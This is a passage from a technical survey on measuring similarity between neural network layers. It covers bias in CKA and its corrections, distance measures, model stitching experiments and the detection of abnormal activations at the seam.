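The standard calculation can give unrelated layers a high similarity score when they have more neurons than there are inputs. Suppose two layers with $p_1$ and $p_2$ neurons contain only independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. A diagonal entry of $K$ is the sum of $p_1$ squares, so it is close to $p_1$. An off-diagonal entry is the sum of $p_1$ products with random signs, which mostly cancel, so its size is only about $\sqrt{p_1}$. As the layers get wider, the diagonal entries become much larger than the rest, and $K$ and $L$ both approach multiples of the identity matrix. The two Gram matrices are then nearly proportional, so CKA is high even though the layers are unrelated.

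The sizes of these entries also give the score. The diagonals contribute about $n p_1 p_2$ to the numerator, while the off-diagonal products cancel on average. The squared entries of $K$ add up to about $n p_1^2 + n^2 p_1$, and likewise for $L$, so

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{n p_1 p_2}{\sqrt{(n p_1^2 + n^2 p_1)(n p_2^2 + n^2 p_2)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + n/p_1)(1 + n/p_2)}}.$$

With 100 inputs and 10,000 neurons in each layer, pure noise scores 0.99. With 10,000 inputs and 100 neurons, it scores 0.01.

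*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) measured this effect by comparing a random matrix of 1,024 inputs by 1,024 neurons with random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 neurons. Standard CKA rose steadily with the number of neurons. The formula predicts a rise from 0.07 to 0.71. The score would get close to 1 only if both matrices had many more neurons than inputs.

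Such shapes are common. A convolutional layer with 64 channels on a 32 by 32 grid has 65,536 activations per image, more than the number of images in CIFAR-10. Real activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so the inflation is smaller than you would expect from the neuron count, but it is still present.

Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2025), in *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)*, ran into this problem when they used CKA to train new modules. They wanted to build the language model GPT-2 Small by matching its blocks to those of GPT-2 Large. The randomly initialised small blocks already had a CKA of 0.98 with the trained large ones, so training could barely raise the score, and the finished model gained little. They plotted the Gram matrices for batches of 256 examples and found a few very large values on the diagonals, which they blamed for the high score.

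The explanation is plausible. If each row held the activations for a whole 128-token sequence, a GPT-2 Small row would have 98,304 entries, and the formula would give pure noise a score of about 0.998. Some of the 0.98 could still reflect real similarity, since both networks processed the same text.

### Correcting the score

Shuffling is the simplest way to find out how much of a CKA score reflects real similarity. The test keeps $X$ fixed, puts the rows of $Y$ in random order and recalculates CKA. This leaves the activations unchanged but breaks the match between the rows of $Y$ and their inputs. In the three-input example, the values of $y$ can be matched to the inputs in three distinct ways, which score 0.75, 0.75 and 0. The average is 0.5, so the original 0.75 is no evidence that the layers are alike.

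Murphy and colleagues did this with recordings of human brain activity, which they compared with the layers of two image classifiers. For fMRI recordings, standard CKA was only slightly higher with the correct pairing than with a shuffled one, and for MEG recordings there was no difference.

Since the diagonals cause the inflation, the usual correction is to remove them. Le Song and colleagues derived an unbiased estimator of HSIC in 2007, which means that its average over random samples of inputs equals the true value. With $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ for the Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero, and $\mathbf{1}$ for a column of ones, it is

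$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K \tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf 1^\top \tilde K \mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top \tilde L \mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top \tilde K \tilde L \mathbf 1\right].$$

The first term compares the off-diagonal entries, and the other two do the centring without reintroducing the diagonals. The formula needs at least four inputs. (The *Network of Theseus* preprint misprints it, with the trace $\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K \tilde L)$ in all three terms.) Using this estimator for all three HSIC values gives debiased CKA, which ranges from −1 to 1. In Murphy and colleagues' tests, it stayed near zero for random and shuffled data. It also solved the GPT-2 problem for Subramaniam and colleagues, but in their other conversions it did no better than standard CKA, and sometimes worse.

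Some recent work routinely uses the debiased version. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, used it to compare a language model with an image model on 1,024 captioned pictures. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) applies it to layers of 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, using 25,000 inputs, and reports scores of 0.00054 or less for a shuffled control. With that many inputs, even the standard score would be only about 0.04 to 0.08 for unrelated noise.

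*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) points out that debiased CKA still depends on the number of neurons, because it corrects only for the limited number of inputs. This matters most in neuroscience, where electrodes record a small fraction of the neurons in a brain region. In an artificial network, researchers can record every neuron in a layer, so this is a problem only if they treat the layer as a sample from a wider layer.

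Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, proved that when neurons are a random sample, CKA has no unbiased estimator at all. Their proof uses a simple case. All neurons in the first system respond to inputs with the same pattern. In the second system, a fraction $p$ of neurons respond with that pattern and the rest with an unrelated one. The true CKA is then

$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{p^2 + (1-p)^2}}.$$

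An experimenter who samples $N$ neurons from the second system learns about $p$ only from the number that show the first pattern. The probability of each count is a polynomial in $p$, so the average result of any estimator is too. The true value is not a polynomial in $p$, so no estimator can be right on average for every $p$. By the same argument, the squared Procrustes distance has no unbiased estimator.

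Xiong and colleagues instead study a distance built from the same ingredients. Let $\bar K = K/p_1$ and $\bar L = L/p_2$ be the centred Gram matrices divided by the numbers of neurons. For a given set of activations, the squared Centered Kernel Distance (CKD) is

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\|\bar K - \bar L\|_F^2.$$

This expands into a sum of HSIC terms, with none divided by another, so it does have an unbiased estimator, which leaves out every product that would pair an input or a neuron with itself. The typical error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n + 1/p$, however complex the inputs are. Adding inputs without adding neurons therefore soon stops reducing the error, and Xiong and colleagues recommend keeping the two numbers about equal.

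CKD's drawback is that it depends on scale. For $x$ and $y$ above it is $22/9$, or about 2.4, but doubling every activation in $y$ raises it to 56.4. This makes it less suitable for judging whether one layer could replace another, since a stitching layer can undo such a change with a single multiplication. Xiong and colleagues present CKD as easier to estimate than CKA, not as a better measure. They found that it ranked the similarities among four image networks and six recordings from monkey brains more accurately than CKA did when the samples of inputs and neurons were small.

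### Convergence and sample size

The bias has also affected a broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that networks become more alike as they grow, even when one processes images and another text. Larger networks are usually wider, which raises the standard CKA of unrelated layers. They are also deeper, and researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks produce 144 scores and two 48-layer networks produce 2,304, so the deeper pair is more likely to get a high score by chance.

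Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects by shuffling. They repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers, many times with mismatched inputs, then reset the zero point to a score that the shuffled runs rarely exceeded. After this correction, the trend towards greater similarity largely disappeared for CKA and related scores.

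It survived for a score based only on whether two networks give an input the same nearest neighbours. The chance level for this score is $k/(n-1)$ when $k$ neighbours are counted among $n$ inputs, whatever the width of the layers. The result suggests that the networks agree more on which inputs are close together than on the overall arrangement. However, resetting the zero point does not remove every distortion from the rest of the scale, and Xiong and colleagues object that the method does not remove the bias from sampling inputs or neurons.

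The amount of training data matters differently, because it changes the networks themselves. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained pairs of networks on separate noisy datasets and compared them with a neighbour-based score. The networks were least alike near the point where a network has just enough capacity to fit its training data exactly, so more training data did not always make them more alike.

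A formula derived for a simple two-layer linear network gives the correlation between what two copies of the network learn. If the signal has ten times the variance of the noise, the correlation is 0.42 with half as many training examples as input dimensions, 0 with equal numbers, and 0.91 with twice as many examples. More similar networks did not always perform better on new data, which complicates the Anna Karenina idea that successful networks are alike.

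### A low score with the same accuracy

CKA and stitching can disagree even with unlimited data. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a residual network to itself at one layer, using a connector that at first passed the activations through unchanged, so the CKA at the seam was 1. They then trained the connector with a loss that rewarded accuracy but penalised CKA. The CKA fell below 0.7, while the accuracy stayed almost the same.

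When ordinary trained connectors joined different ResNets, the CKA between the connector's output and the receiver's own activations averaged 0.92, and for Tiny-10 it averaged 0.88. By this measure, the network with the altered connector was less similar to its original self than two separately trained networks usually are to each other. A linear connector can lower CKA by changing how much the activations vary in directions that the later layers hardly use. The experiment deliberately searched for a low score, so it does not show that CKA and accuracy usually diverge this much.

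### Training a module to raise its CKA

Because CKA is differentiable, it can also serve as a training loss. Subramaniam and colleagues minimise

$$1 - \mathrm{CKA}(X, Y),$$

where $X$ holds the new module's activations and $Y$ those of the part it replaces. The two parts can have different widths, which an ordinary squared error does not allow without an extra map between them.

But this loss constrains only how the activations for different inputs are arranged relative to one another. Suppose the old part outputs $(1, 0, -1)$ for three inputs, and the next layer applies ReLU and passes on $(1, 0, 0)$. A new module that outputs $(-1, 0, 1)$ has a CKA of exactly 1 with the old part, but ReLU turns its output into $(0, 0, 1)$, so the next layer responds to the third input instead of the first. An output of $(101, 100, 99)$ also has a CKA of 1, since centring removes the constant 100. In a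 wider layer, the module's output could be rotated in any direction without changing the loss. Csiszárik and colleagues rejected CKA as an objective for direct matching because most of the solutions that score equally well do not work with the receiver's next layer.

A score of 1 guarantees that an affine stitching layer can repair the mismatch, at least on the inputs used for the comparison. The two centred Gram matrices are then proportional, so the activations differ only by a rotation or reflection, a uniform scaling and a constant offset, all of which an affine layer can undo. A score slightly below 1 doesn't guarantee this, because the remaining difference may lie in a low-variance direction that the next layer depends on. After the matching stage, Subramaniam and colleagues train the whole converted network on the task, which lets its layers adapt to one another's coordinates without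 an added connector.

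## Joining distant layers of the same network

Bansal and colleagues joined networks at matching depths and took the low penalties as a sign that the joined layers do similar work. That inference is much weaker if layers that do very different work can be joined just as well. A similarity test should distinguish the early layers of an image classifier, which respond to features such as edges and colours, from the last layers, which mostly separate the classes.

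### Late layers in early positions

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues worked with 16 small residual networks of 10 to 18 layers, each trained on CIFAR-10 to over 90% accuracy. For every ordered pair of networks, they joined each residual block of the sender to each block of the receiver. If the two blocks had grids of different sizes, the connector also resized the grid. They expected each layer to fit only one or two layers of the receiver, at about the same depth.

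Instead, almost any join worked as long as the sender's block came later than the receiver's. The joined networks reached close to 90% accuracy even when the two blocks were far apart. Joins from an early block to a much later one failed. For networks of different lengths, what mattered was relative depth: block $i$ of a sender with $I$ blocks could replace block $j$ of a receiver with $J$ blocks whenever

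$$\frac{j}{J} \le \frac{i}{I}.$$

The pattern was the same whether ResNet-18 sent activations to the deeper ResNet-34 or received them from it. Joins involving an untrained network mostly failed, so the connectors were not simply learning the task themselves. The exceptions were joined networks with very few untrained layers.

Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that late layers contain everything the receiver needs. They might keep nearly all the detail of the image, contrary to the common view that networks discard detail from layer to layer. Or they might keep little besides the class, in which case the connector only has to pass the class on. The second, which they call the hacking hypothesis, is that the connector produces activations quite unlike those the receiver normally gets, but that still result in the right answer.

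Balogh and Jelasity point out that the final layers of a classifier tend to gather the images of each class into a cluster. With ten classes and tight clusters, the connector only needs to map each cluster to an output that the receiver labels correctly. An affine map can send ten points to any ten targets if the points span nine dimensions, and the last blocks of ResNet-18 have 512 channels, which leaves enough room for this. Training doesn't require the targets to resemble the activations of real images, so the receiver could label images correctly even if they don't.

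To test the hacking hypothesis, Hernandez and colleagues trained a second set of connectors by direct matching and measured how far the outputs of both sets were from the receiver's own activations. If the task-trained connectors were hacking the receiver, their squared error should have been many orders of magnitude larger. On average it was larger, but the ratio ranged from 1.7 to about 1,000 across four sets of results, and they considered the test inconclusive.

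They also joined intermediate layers to the network's input, so that the connector had to produce an image. Connectors from later layers produced coarser images. This fits the view that late layers lose detail, although training a connector only to get the class right does not require its images to be faithful.

### A layer compared with itself

Balogh and Jelasity used a simpler check by stitching a network to itself. If both cuts are after the same block, the ideal connector is the identity map, which leaves the network unchanged. Cutting after different blocks makes the stitched network skip or repeat blocks. For example, connecting block 8's output to block 2's input makes blocks 2 to 8 run twice, first on the image and then on the connector's output. Any reasonable similarity score should rate each layer as most similar to itself.

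The experiments used ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti), each trained from a different random start. The ResNets averaged 93.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the transformers 88.9%. The networks were cut after each of their 8 residual blocks or 12 transformer blocks. Direct matching used a least-squares map computed from 100 training images. Task-loss matching started from that map and trained it on the labels for 30 epochs.

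The table gives the share of layers for which each score identified the right match. In the first two columns of figures, the right match is the layer itself. In the last two, it is the layer at the same depth in a separately trained network, as in the test by Kornblith and colleagues.

| Score | Itself, ResNet-18 | Itself, ViT-Ti | Other network, ResNet-18 | Other network, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
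| Task-loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, scored by remaining distance | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19.17% | 18.33% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 100% | 100% | 12.50% | 8.33% |
| Random guessing | 12.50% | 8.33% | 12.50% | 8.33% |

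Task-loss matching failed to match 29 of the 80 ResNet layers and 91 of the 120 transformer layers to themselves. These failures are serious because training started from a connector that was already correct. A score of 100% on this test is unremarkable for CKA and the other geometric scores, which by construction give two identical activation matrices the best possible value.

The percentages make the failure look a little worse than it is. Many of the joined networks come close to full accuracy, so which layer counts as the most similar depends on tiny differences. But a score that is nearly the same for distant layers is not much use for telling layers apart.

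The comparison between networks is harder. On ResNets, CKA did best, direct matching scored by distance came close, and projection-weighted CCA did no better than guessing. On vision transformers every score did badly. CKA found the right layer about a third of the time, and both stitching methods scored by accuracy were barely above chance.

The poor results on transformers may be due to the scores, or to the assumption that separately trained transformers do the same work at the same depth. Balogh and Jelasity see these results as further support for a finding by Raghu and colleagues that the layers of a vision transformer are more alike than those of a convolutional network. If neighbouring layers are nearly the same, identifying a layer's exact counterpart is difficult and perhaps not very meaningful.

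### Detecting abnormal activations

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that training on the task leads the connector to produce out-of-distribution activations, meaning activations unlike those the layer receives in its own network. This is a version of the hacking hypothesis. They tested it by checking whether the connector's output resembles the activations that any ordinary image produces, which is a better test than using squared error to compare the output with the correct activations for the same image.

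For each layer they trained a separate network, the detector, which takes that layer's activations as input. It is first of all a classifier and gives each class $c$ a score $d_c(z)$ for activations $z$. From these scores they computed an energy,

$$E(z) = -\log \sum_{c} e^{d_c(z)}.$$

The energy is low when at least one class has a high score. With ten classes, a score of 25 for one class and 0 for the others gives an energy of −25, while scores of 0 for all ten give about −2.3.

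Training had two stages. Balogh and Jelasity first taught the detector to classify ordinary images from their activations. They then fine-tuned it on two sets of activations: $z_{\text{in}}$ from synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10, and $z_{\text{out}}$ from a collection of 300,000 unrelated images. To the classification loss they added

$$0.1\left[\max(0,\, E(z_{\text{in}}) + 25)^2 + \max(0,\, -7 - E(z_{\text{out}}))^2\right],$$

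which pushes the energy of ordinary images below −25 and that of unrelated images above −7. The detectors had to be about as large as a whole classifier, because smaller ones could not separate the two groups at deep layers.

The detectors' training data contained no connector outputs. This matters because a detector trained to spot such outputs might have relied on some trivial difference. To test a connector, Balogh and Jelasity compared the energies of its outputs with those of the receiver's own activations using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen connector output has a higher energy than a randomly chosen genuine activation. A value of 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two perfectly.

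These are some of their results for a ResNet-18 stitched to itself by task-loss matching.

| Join | Effect on the network | Relative accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 to block 8 | Skips blocks 2–8 | 40% | 0.98 |
| Block 1 to block 4 | Skips blocks 2–4 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Block 4 to block 4 | None | 100% | 0.55 |
| Block 6 to block 6 | None | 100% | 0.89 |
| Block 8 to block 4 | Repeats blocks 5–8 | 100% | 1.00 |
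| Block 8 to block 1 | Repeats blocks 2–8 | 100% | 1.00 |

When the connector passed the output of block 8 to the position after block 1, the network kept its full accuracy, but the detector perfectly distinguished the connector's outputs from genuine activations. When the connector joined block 6 to itself, the detector had an AUROC of 0.89, even though the identity map would have left the activations unchanged. Training therefore moved the connector away from this perfect solution and towards one that produced abnormal activations.

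Oddly, the AUROC for the join from block 8 to block 7 was 0.10, so the detector usually rated the connector's outputs as *more* normal than the genuine activations. Low energy goes with high class scores, so the connector may have exaggerated the evidence for the class. These outputs also differ from genuine activations, but in the opposite direction from the one the detector was trained to flag.

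Resizing the grids could also have caused the abnormal activations. With the receiver cut after block 1, the AUROC was 0.55 and 0.53 for senders cut after blocks 1 and 2, which have the same grid size as the target, and 1.00 for every later sender. Balogh and Jelasity therefore built a ResNet whose grid stays the same size throughout. Distant layers still joined well, and their connectors still produced abnormal activations. The vision transformers, which need no resizing, gave similar results. On ImageNet, five epochs of training were enough to join distant layers of a ViT-Ti with high accuracy.

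These experiments show that a joined network can be accurate while its activations are abnormal, but not that the abnormal activations make it accurate. The join from block 1 to block 8 also produced abnormal activations, and it reached only 40% of the original accuracy. A late sender has an advantage because it has already computed most of the answer, as in the first explanation by Hernandez and colleagues. The detector results also indicate that the connector passes this answer on in a form the receiver does not normally get.

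### Direct matching as the remedy

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching for measuring similarity. In their experiments, it gave high accuracy only where the detector classified the connector's outputs as normal, and low accuracy elsewhere.

They also checked whether the score falls when a layer becomes less useful. They reduced a layer's activations to fewer and fewer directions and measured the accuracy of a linear probe at each step. Across three datasets and both architectures, the rank correlation between the loss of probe accuracy and the loss of similarity was 0.86 to 0.92 for direct matching scored by accuracy, and 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA. In a second test, which compared layers from separately trained networks, the two measures did about equally well.

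The main objection to direct matching is that it penalises differences that the later layers ignore. If the score is the distance remaining after the fit, these differences make two layers look less similar than they are for the task. The harm is smaller when the score is accuracy, because least squares fits each receiver neuron separately, so a poor fit for a neuron that later layers ignore does not worsen the fit for the others.

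Even then, the connector with the smallest squared error may not be the best one for a nonlinear network. Suppose a later layer responds only when a certain neuron exceeds 5. From the sender's activations, we can determine only that an image belongs to a group in which this neuron is 8 for 60% of the images and 0 for the rest. The least-squares prediction is the average, 4.8, so the later layer never responds and is wrong for 60% of the group. A connector trained on the task could output 8 instead and be wrong for only 40%.

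Hernandez and colleagues could not get high accuracy from direct matching, even though they trained these connectors for 30 epochs and the task-trained ones for only 4. They suggest that direct matching lacks information about which directions in the activations matter for the task. Csiszárik and colleagues did much better with the exact least-squares solution on ResNet-20, so the low accuracy may be partly due to gradient training. The maps that Balogh and Jelasity used might also improve if fitted on more than 100 images, since each output neuron in the last blocks has 513 parameters to fit.

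A high score from direct matching is therefore good evidence that two layers are functionally similar, but a low score may only mean that the least-squares fit was a poor compromise. With task-loss matching, high scores are less reliable evidence than low ones.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) gives evidence that labels do not cause the asymmetry between late and early layers. Connectors trained without labels to match the receiver's activations at several later layers (functional latent alignment) also joined late layers to early positions more easily than early layers to late positions. Late activations thus seem to contain enough information to reproduce some of the receiver's later processing as well as its final answer.

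The same work suggests fixing this by averaging the scores for the two directions. In the ResNet-18 results above, joining block 8 to block 1 gives 100% and joining block 1 to block 8 gives 40%, so the average is 70%, well below the 100% for either block joined to itself. With averaging, self-stitching identified the corresponding layers accurately. Averaging improves the ranking of layers, but it doesn't make the activations at the seam more normal.

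### Early layers joined to late ones

Joins from early layers to much later ones, which failed with an affine connector, can succeed with a more powerful one. In *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching*, Traft (2026) tried to connect very low layers to very high ones, including layers from different architectures. The method resizes the grid by interpolation and replaces the affine map with nonlinear adapters, some of which have a narrow middle layer (a bottleneck) to save computation. Joined this way, the lower layers of a ResNet-50 and the upper layers of Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer, came close to the original models' accuracy on ImageNet.

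This is useful for building new networks out of old parts, which is Traft's aim. It is much weaker evidence that the joined layers are alike, unless the same adapter fails with an untrained ResNet-50. Balogh and Jelasity similarly argue that, more generally, practical uses of stitching can succeed for reasons other than similarity between the parts.

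## Joining colour patches and random noise to a digit classifier

Balogh and Jelasity suggested that distant layers are easy to join because late activations form one cluster per class, and a connector only has to move each cluster to a place where the receiver gives the right answer. If so, the clusters could come from any source. In the workshop paper *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, Smith and Marcu (2024) argued that stitched networks can reach the same answers from very different information. The following year, Smith and colleagues tested extreme cases by joining a digit classifier to a network trained only on plain colours, and then to random numbers.

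The concern was shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy cue that happens to correlate with the label. Two bird classifiers may be equally accurate even though one relies on the bird's shape and the other on its plumage. They will behave differently on a bird with unusual plumage, so a similarity test should distinguish them.

### Digits on coloured backgrounds

The experiments start from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Smith and colleagues added coloured backgrounds in several ways and trained a separate ResNet-18 on each version.

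| Version | Image | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | Digit on the colour that always goes with it | Digit |
| Digit | Digit on a random one of the ten colours | Digit |
| Colour | Digit on a random one of the ten colours | Colour |
| Colour-Only | Plain colour, no digit | Colour |

The colours varied by about 10% from image to image so that a network could not memorise exact pixel values. Smith and colleagues used the same kind of connector as Bansal and colleagues. They joined networks at matching depths, before each of four residual blocks and before the final classifier, and counted a join as successful if the joined network was at least as accurate as the intact receiver.

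In the first test, the Digit network was the receiver, and the connector was trained and tested on Correlated images. Every sender succeeded at every cut, including the Colour network, which had learned to ignore shape. At the first cut, the Colour-Only sender raised accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%.

A joined network could outscore its receiver without the sender having better features. The Colour-Only network, which had never seen a digit, got 68.6% of the Correlated images right by itself and 98.5% with the Digit network as sender. The Digit network also improved with the Colour-Only network as sender, so if a higher score meant better features, each network's features would have to be better than the other's. Joining the Digit network to itself also raised its accuracy, to 99.5%. The likely reason is that the connector used colour, a cue in its training images that the Digit network had learned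 to do without.

Smith and colleagues also counted the directions with more than negligible variance in the receiver's activations just after the seam. At two of the five cuts, this count differed clearly between Digit and Correlated senders. The receiver was therefore processing different kinds of activations, although the difference did not show in its accuracy.

This test has a weakness, because a network trained to classify colours may still pass on some information about shape, and the connector could have used it.

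### A sender that has never seen a digit

To close the loophole, Smith and colleagues trained and tested the connector on plain colours, with no digits. The sender was a Colour-Only network, and the receiver was now a network trained on ordinary greyscale MNIST, with 99.0% accuracy on digits. The joined network reached 100% accuracy at every cut.

The two percentages refer to different tasks. The receiver never learned to classify colours. Its ten outputs originally stood for the digits 0 to 9, but here they stood for ten colours. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this departs from the procedure of Bansal and colleagues, who trained and tested the connector on the receiver's own task. They changed it because any image of a digit could leak shape information. The result shows that a receiver's later layers can do a new task without retraining. It doesn't show that the usual procedure gave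 a wrong answer, though the Correlated test comes closer to showing that.

An untrained sender also scored 100% at every cut. Plain colours are so easy to tell apart that even random layers keep them separate. A linear probe on an untrained ResNet-18 also classified them perfectly at every depth. By the standard of Bansal and colleagues' control, the test therefore doesn't show what the sender gained from training. Smith and colleagues reply that Bansal and colleagues ran the control for only one of their architectures and never made it a condition for using stitching. They also think the result supports their own explanation, because the connector needs only separate clusters, whatever produced them.

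Another experiment used the same network as sender and receiver but shifted every label by one, so the connector had to make the receiver classify a 7 as an 8. Because the sender and receiver had the same features, the correct alignment was the identity map, which would get almost every image wrong under the shifted labels. The connector still succeeded, especially at the later cuts, though accuracy on greyscale digits fell somewhat at the early ones.

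A weaker connector would not obviously solve the problem, because restricting the connector can also damage joins that should work. Smith and colleagues penalised the size of the connector's weights while joining a colour classifier to a digit classifier. With a mild penalty, accuracy stayed above 99.8% at all six cuts tested. With a penalty ten times as strong, accuracy fell to 60% at one cut, but it also fell to 23% at another cut when they joined the colour classifier to itself.

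### Random numbers in place of a sender

In the most extreme test, Smith and colleagues used no sender network and no images. They drew ten random vectors, one per class, of the size the receiver expected at the cut. For a cut before the second residual block of ResNet-18, each vector had 3,136 numbers (64 channels on a 7 by 7 grid). They added a little random noise to each vector to produce 6,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples per class. With a connector trained on these examples, the Digit network classified the noisy vectors at least as accurately as it classified digits.

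Making the clusters wider reduced the accuracy. At one cut of an MNIST network that scored 98% on its own task, noise with a spread of 0.5 gave 99.7% accuracy, and a spread of 1.0 gave 96.0%. With VGG19, an older network without residual connections, the noise joined well to the Digit network but gave very uneven results with receivers trained on colours. Repeated attempts at the worst of these joins reached only 40% to 80%.

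Smith and colleagues then used ResNet-50 and larger images. In the table, cut 1 is the earliest and cut 6 comes just before the final classifier. The last column gives the accuracy that a join had to match. In the first, second and fourth rows, this is the receiver's accuracy on its own task, and in the third it is the receiver's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Sender | Receiver | Cut 1 | Cut 2 | Cut 3 | Cut 4 | Cut 5 | Cut 6 | To match |
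|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 1,000 clusters | ImageNet | 4.8% | 4.1% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | Bird song | 15.4% | 19.0% | 25.0% | 46.2% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| ImageNet | Stylized ImageNet | 58.4% | 58.6% | 61.5% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized ImageNet | ImageNet | 10.6% | 11.2% | 17.6% | 30.3% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

The bird-song network had learned to recognise ten species from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. When joined to an ImageNet sender, it sorted photographs into ten classes more accurately than it sorted bird song, but only at cut 6, where it reached 88.4%. After cut 6 the receiver is a single linear layer, so the connector and receiver together amount to a linear probe on the sender's activations. The 88.4% therefore measures how well the ImageNet network separates ten of its own classes,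 and depends little on what the receiver learned from bird song.

The noise result at cut 3 is harder to dismiss, because much of the ImageNet network still lies beyond that cut.

Ordinary ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture. Stylized ImageNet is a version of ImageNet in which local texture no longer reveals the class, which pushes networks towards using shape. From cut 3 onwards, an ImageNet sender joined successfully to a network trained on the stylized images, but the reverse join failed at every cut. Smith and colleagues attribute the failure to the stylized network's modest accuracy on its own images, which would leave its clusters less distinct.

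Smith and colleagues found something similar outside classification, using autoencoders. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an image into a short vector and a decoder that rebuilds the image from it. They used a connector to join an encoder trained on pictures of clothing to a decoder trained on digits, and the combined network turned clothes into recognisable digit shapes. To train one version of the connector, they paired clothing vectors with digit vectors so as to keep the total distance between pairs small, which favours an easy mapping. They judged the results by eye.

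### Moving clusters with an affine map

The mathematics behind the cluster explanation is short. Suppose the sender's activations form $C$ tight clusters with centres $c_1, \dots, c_C$ in $d$ dimensions, and the receiver gives the right answers at points $t_1, \dots, t_C$. An affine connector has to satisfy $Mc_k + b = t_k$ for every cluster. Putting all these equations together gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} M & b \end{pmatrix} A = \begin{pmatrix} t_1 & \cdots & t_C \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} c_1 & \cdots & c_C \\ 1 & \cdots & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

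The centres are called affinely independent if the columns of $A$ are linearly independent. In that case $A^\top A$ is invertible, and

$$\begin{pmatrix} M & b \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} t_1 & \cdots & t_C \end{pmatrix}(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$$

solves the equations exactly, wherever the targets are. Since $A$ has $d+1$ rows, its columns can be independent only if $C \le d+1$. Ten clusters need at least nine dimensions, and ten random centres in nine or more dimensions are almost certain to be independent.

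For example, take three colours in two dimensions, with centres at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. We want to send them to $(5,5)$, $(5,9)$ and $(8,5)$, where the receiver answers "0", "1" and "2". The map

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

does this, and other choices of $M$ and $b$ would assign the digits to the colours in any other order. But a fourth colour at $(1,1)$ would have to go to $(8,9)$, whether or not the receiver gives a useful answer there. With four clusters in two dimensions, the connector has run out of freedom.

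The clusters also have to be tight. If an activation lies $e$ away from its cluster's centre, $M$ maps it to a point $Me$ away from the target, and if $M$ makes that difference too large, the receiver may classify it differently. Accuracy fell as Smith and colleagues widened the noise, which fits this explanation.

The argument is exact only at the last cut, where each channel holds a single number. At earlier cuts, the connector applies the same $M$ at every position of the grid. Ten random classes on a 7 by 7 grid have 490 different vectors in total, but 64 channels allow exact control of only 65. However, the connector only needs to produce activations that the receiver labels correctly, rather than match exact targets, and the remaining layers can combine evidence from all 49 positions.

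The ImageNet noise results roughly fit the argument. A standard ResNet-50 has 64 channels at cut 1, 256 at cut 2, 512 at cut 3, 1,024 at cut 4 and 2,048 after that. With a thousand clusters, the join failed at the first two cuts, worked for nearly all clusters at the third, and worked perfectly once there were more than 999 dimensions. However, later cuts also leave less of the receiver in place, and Smith and colleagues think that longer training might have made the early joins work. With only two clusters, the ImageNet network classified them perfectly after one pass through the training data.

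They describe the connector and receiver together as a "complex but fixed probe". On this view, stitching measures whether the sender separates the classes in a form the connector can use. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (2026) accordingly treats finding similar representations as a separate problem from checking whether the joined parts work.

### How much information a perfect join requires

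Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, make this limit precise. They build on the idea, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, that information counts only if a given kind of predictor can use it. Let $\mathcal V$ be a family of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The uncertainty about a label $Y$ given activations $Z$ is the lowest cross-entropy that any member of the family can achieve:

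$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{h \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\left[-\log h(Y \mid Z)\right].$$

The usable information in $Z$ about $Y$ is how much seeing $Z$ lowers this uncertainty. For ten equally common classes, the uncertainty without activations is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, so activations can hold at most that much usable information about the label.

Now let $Z_1$ be the sender's activations, $Z_2$ the receiver's own activations at the seam, and $h_2$ the receiver's later layers. Let $\mathcal V$ contain $h_2$ by itself and $h_2$ preceded by any permitted connector $s$. With CE for the cross-entropy loss, the stitching penalty is

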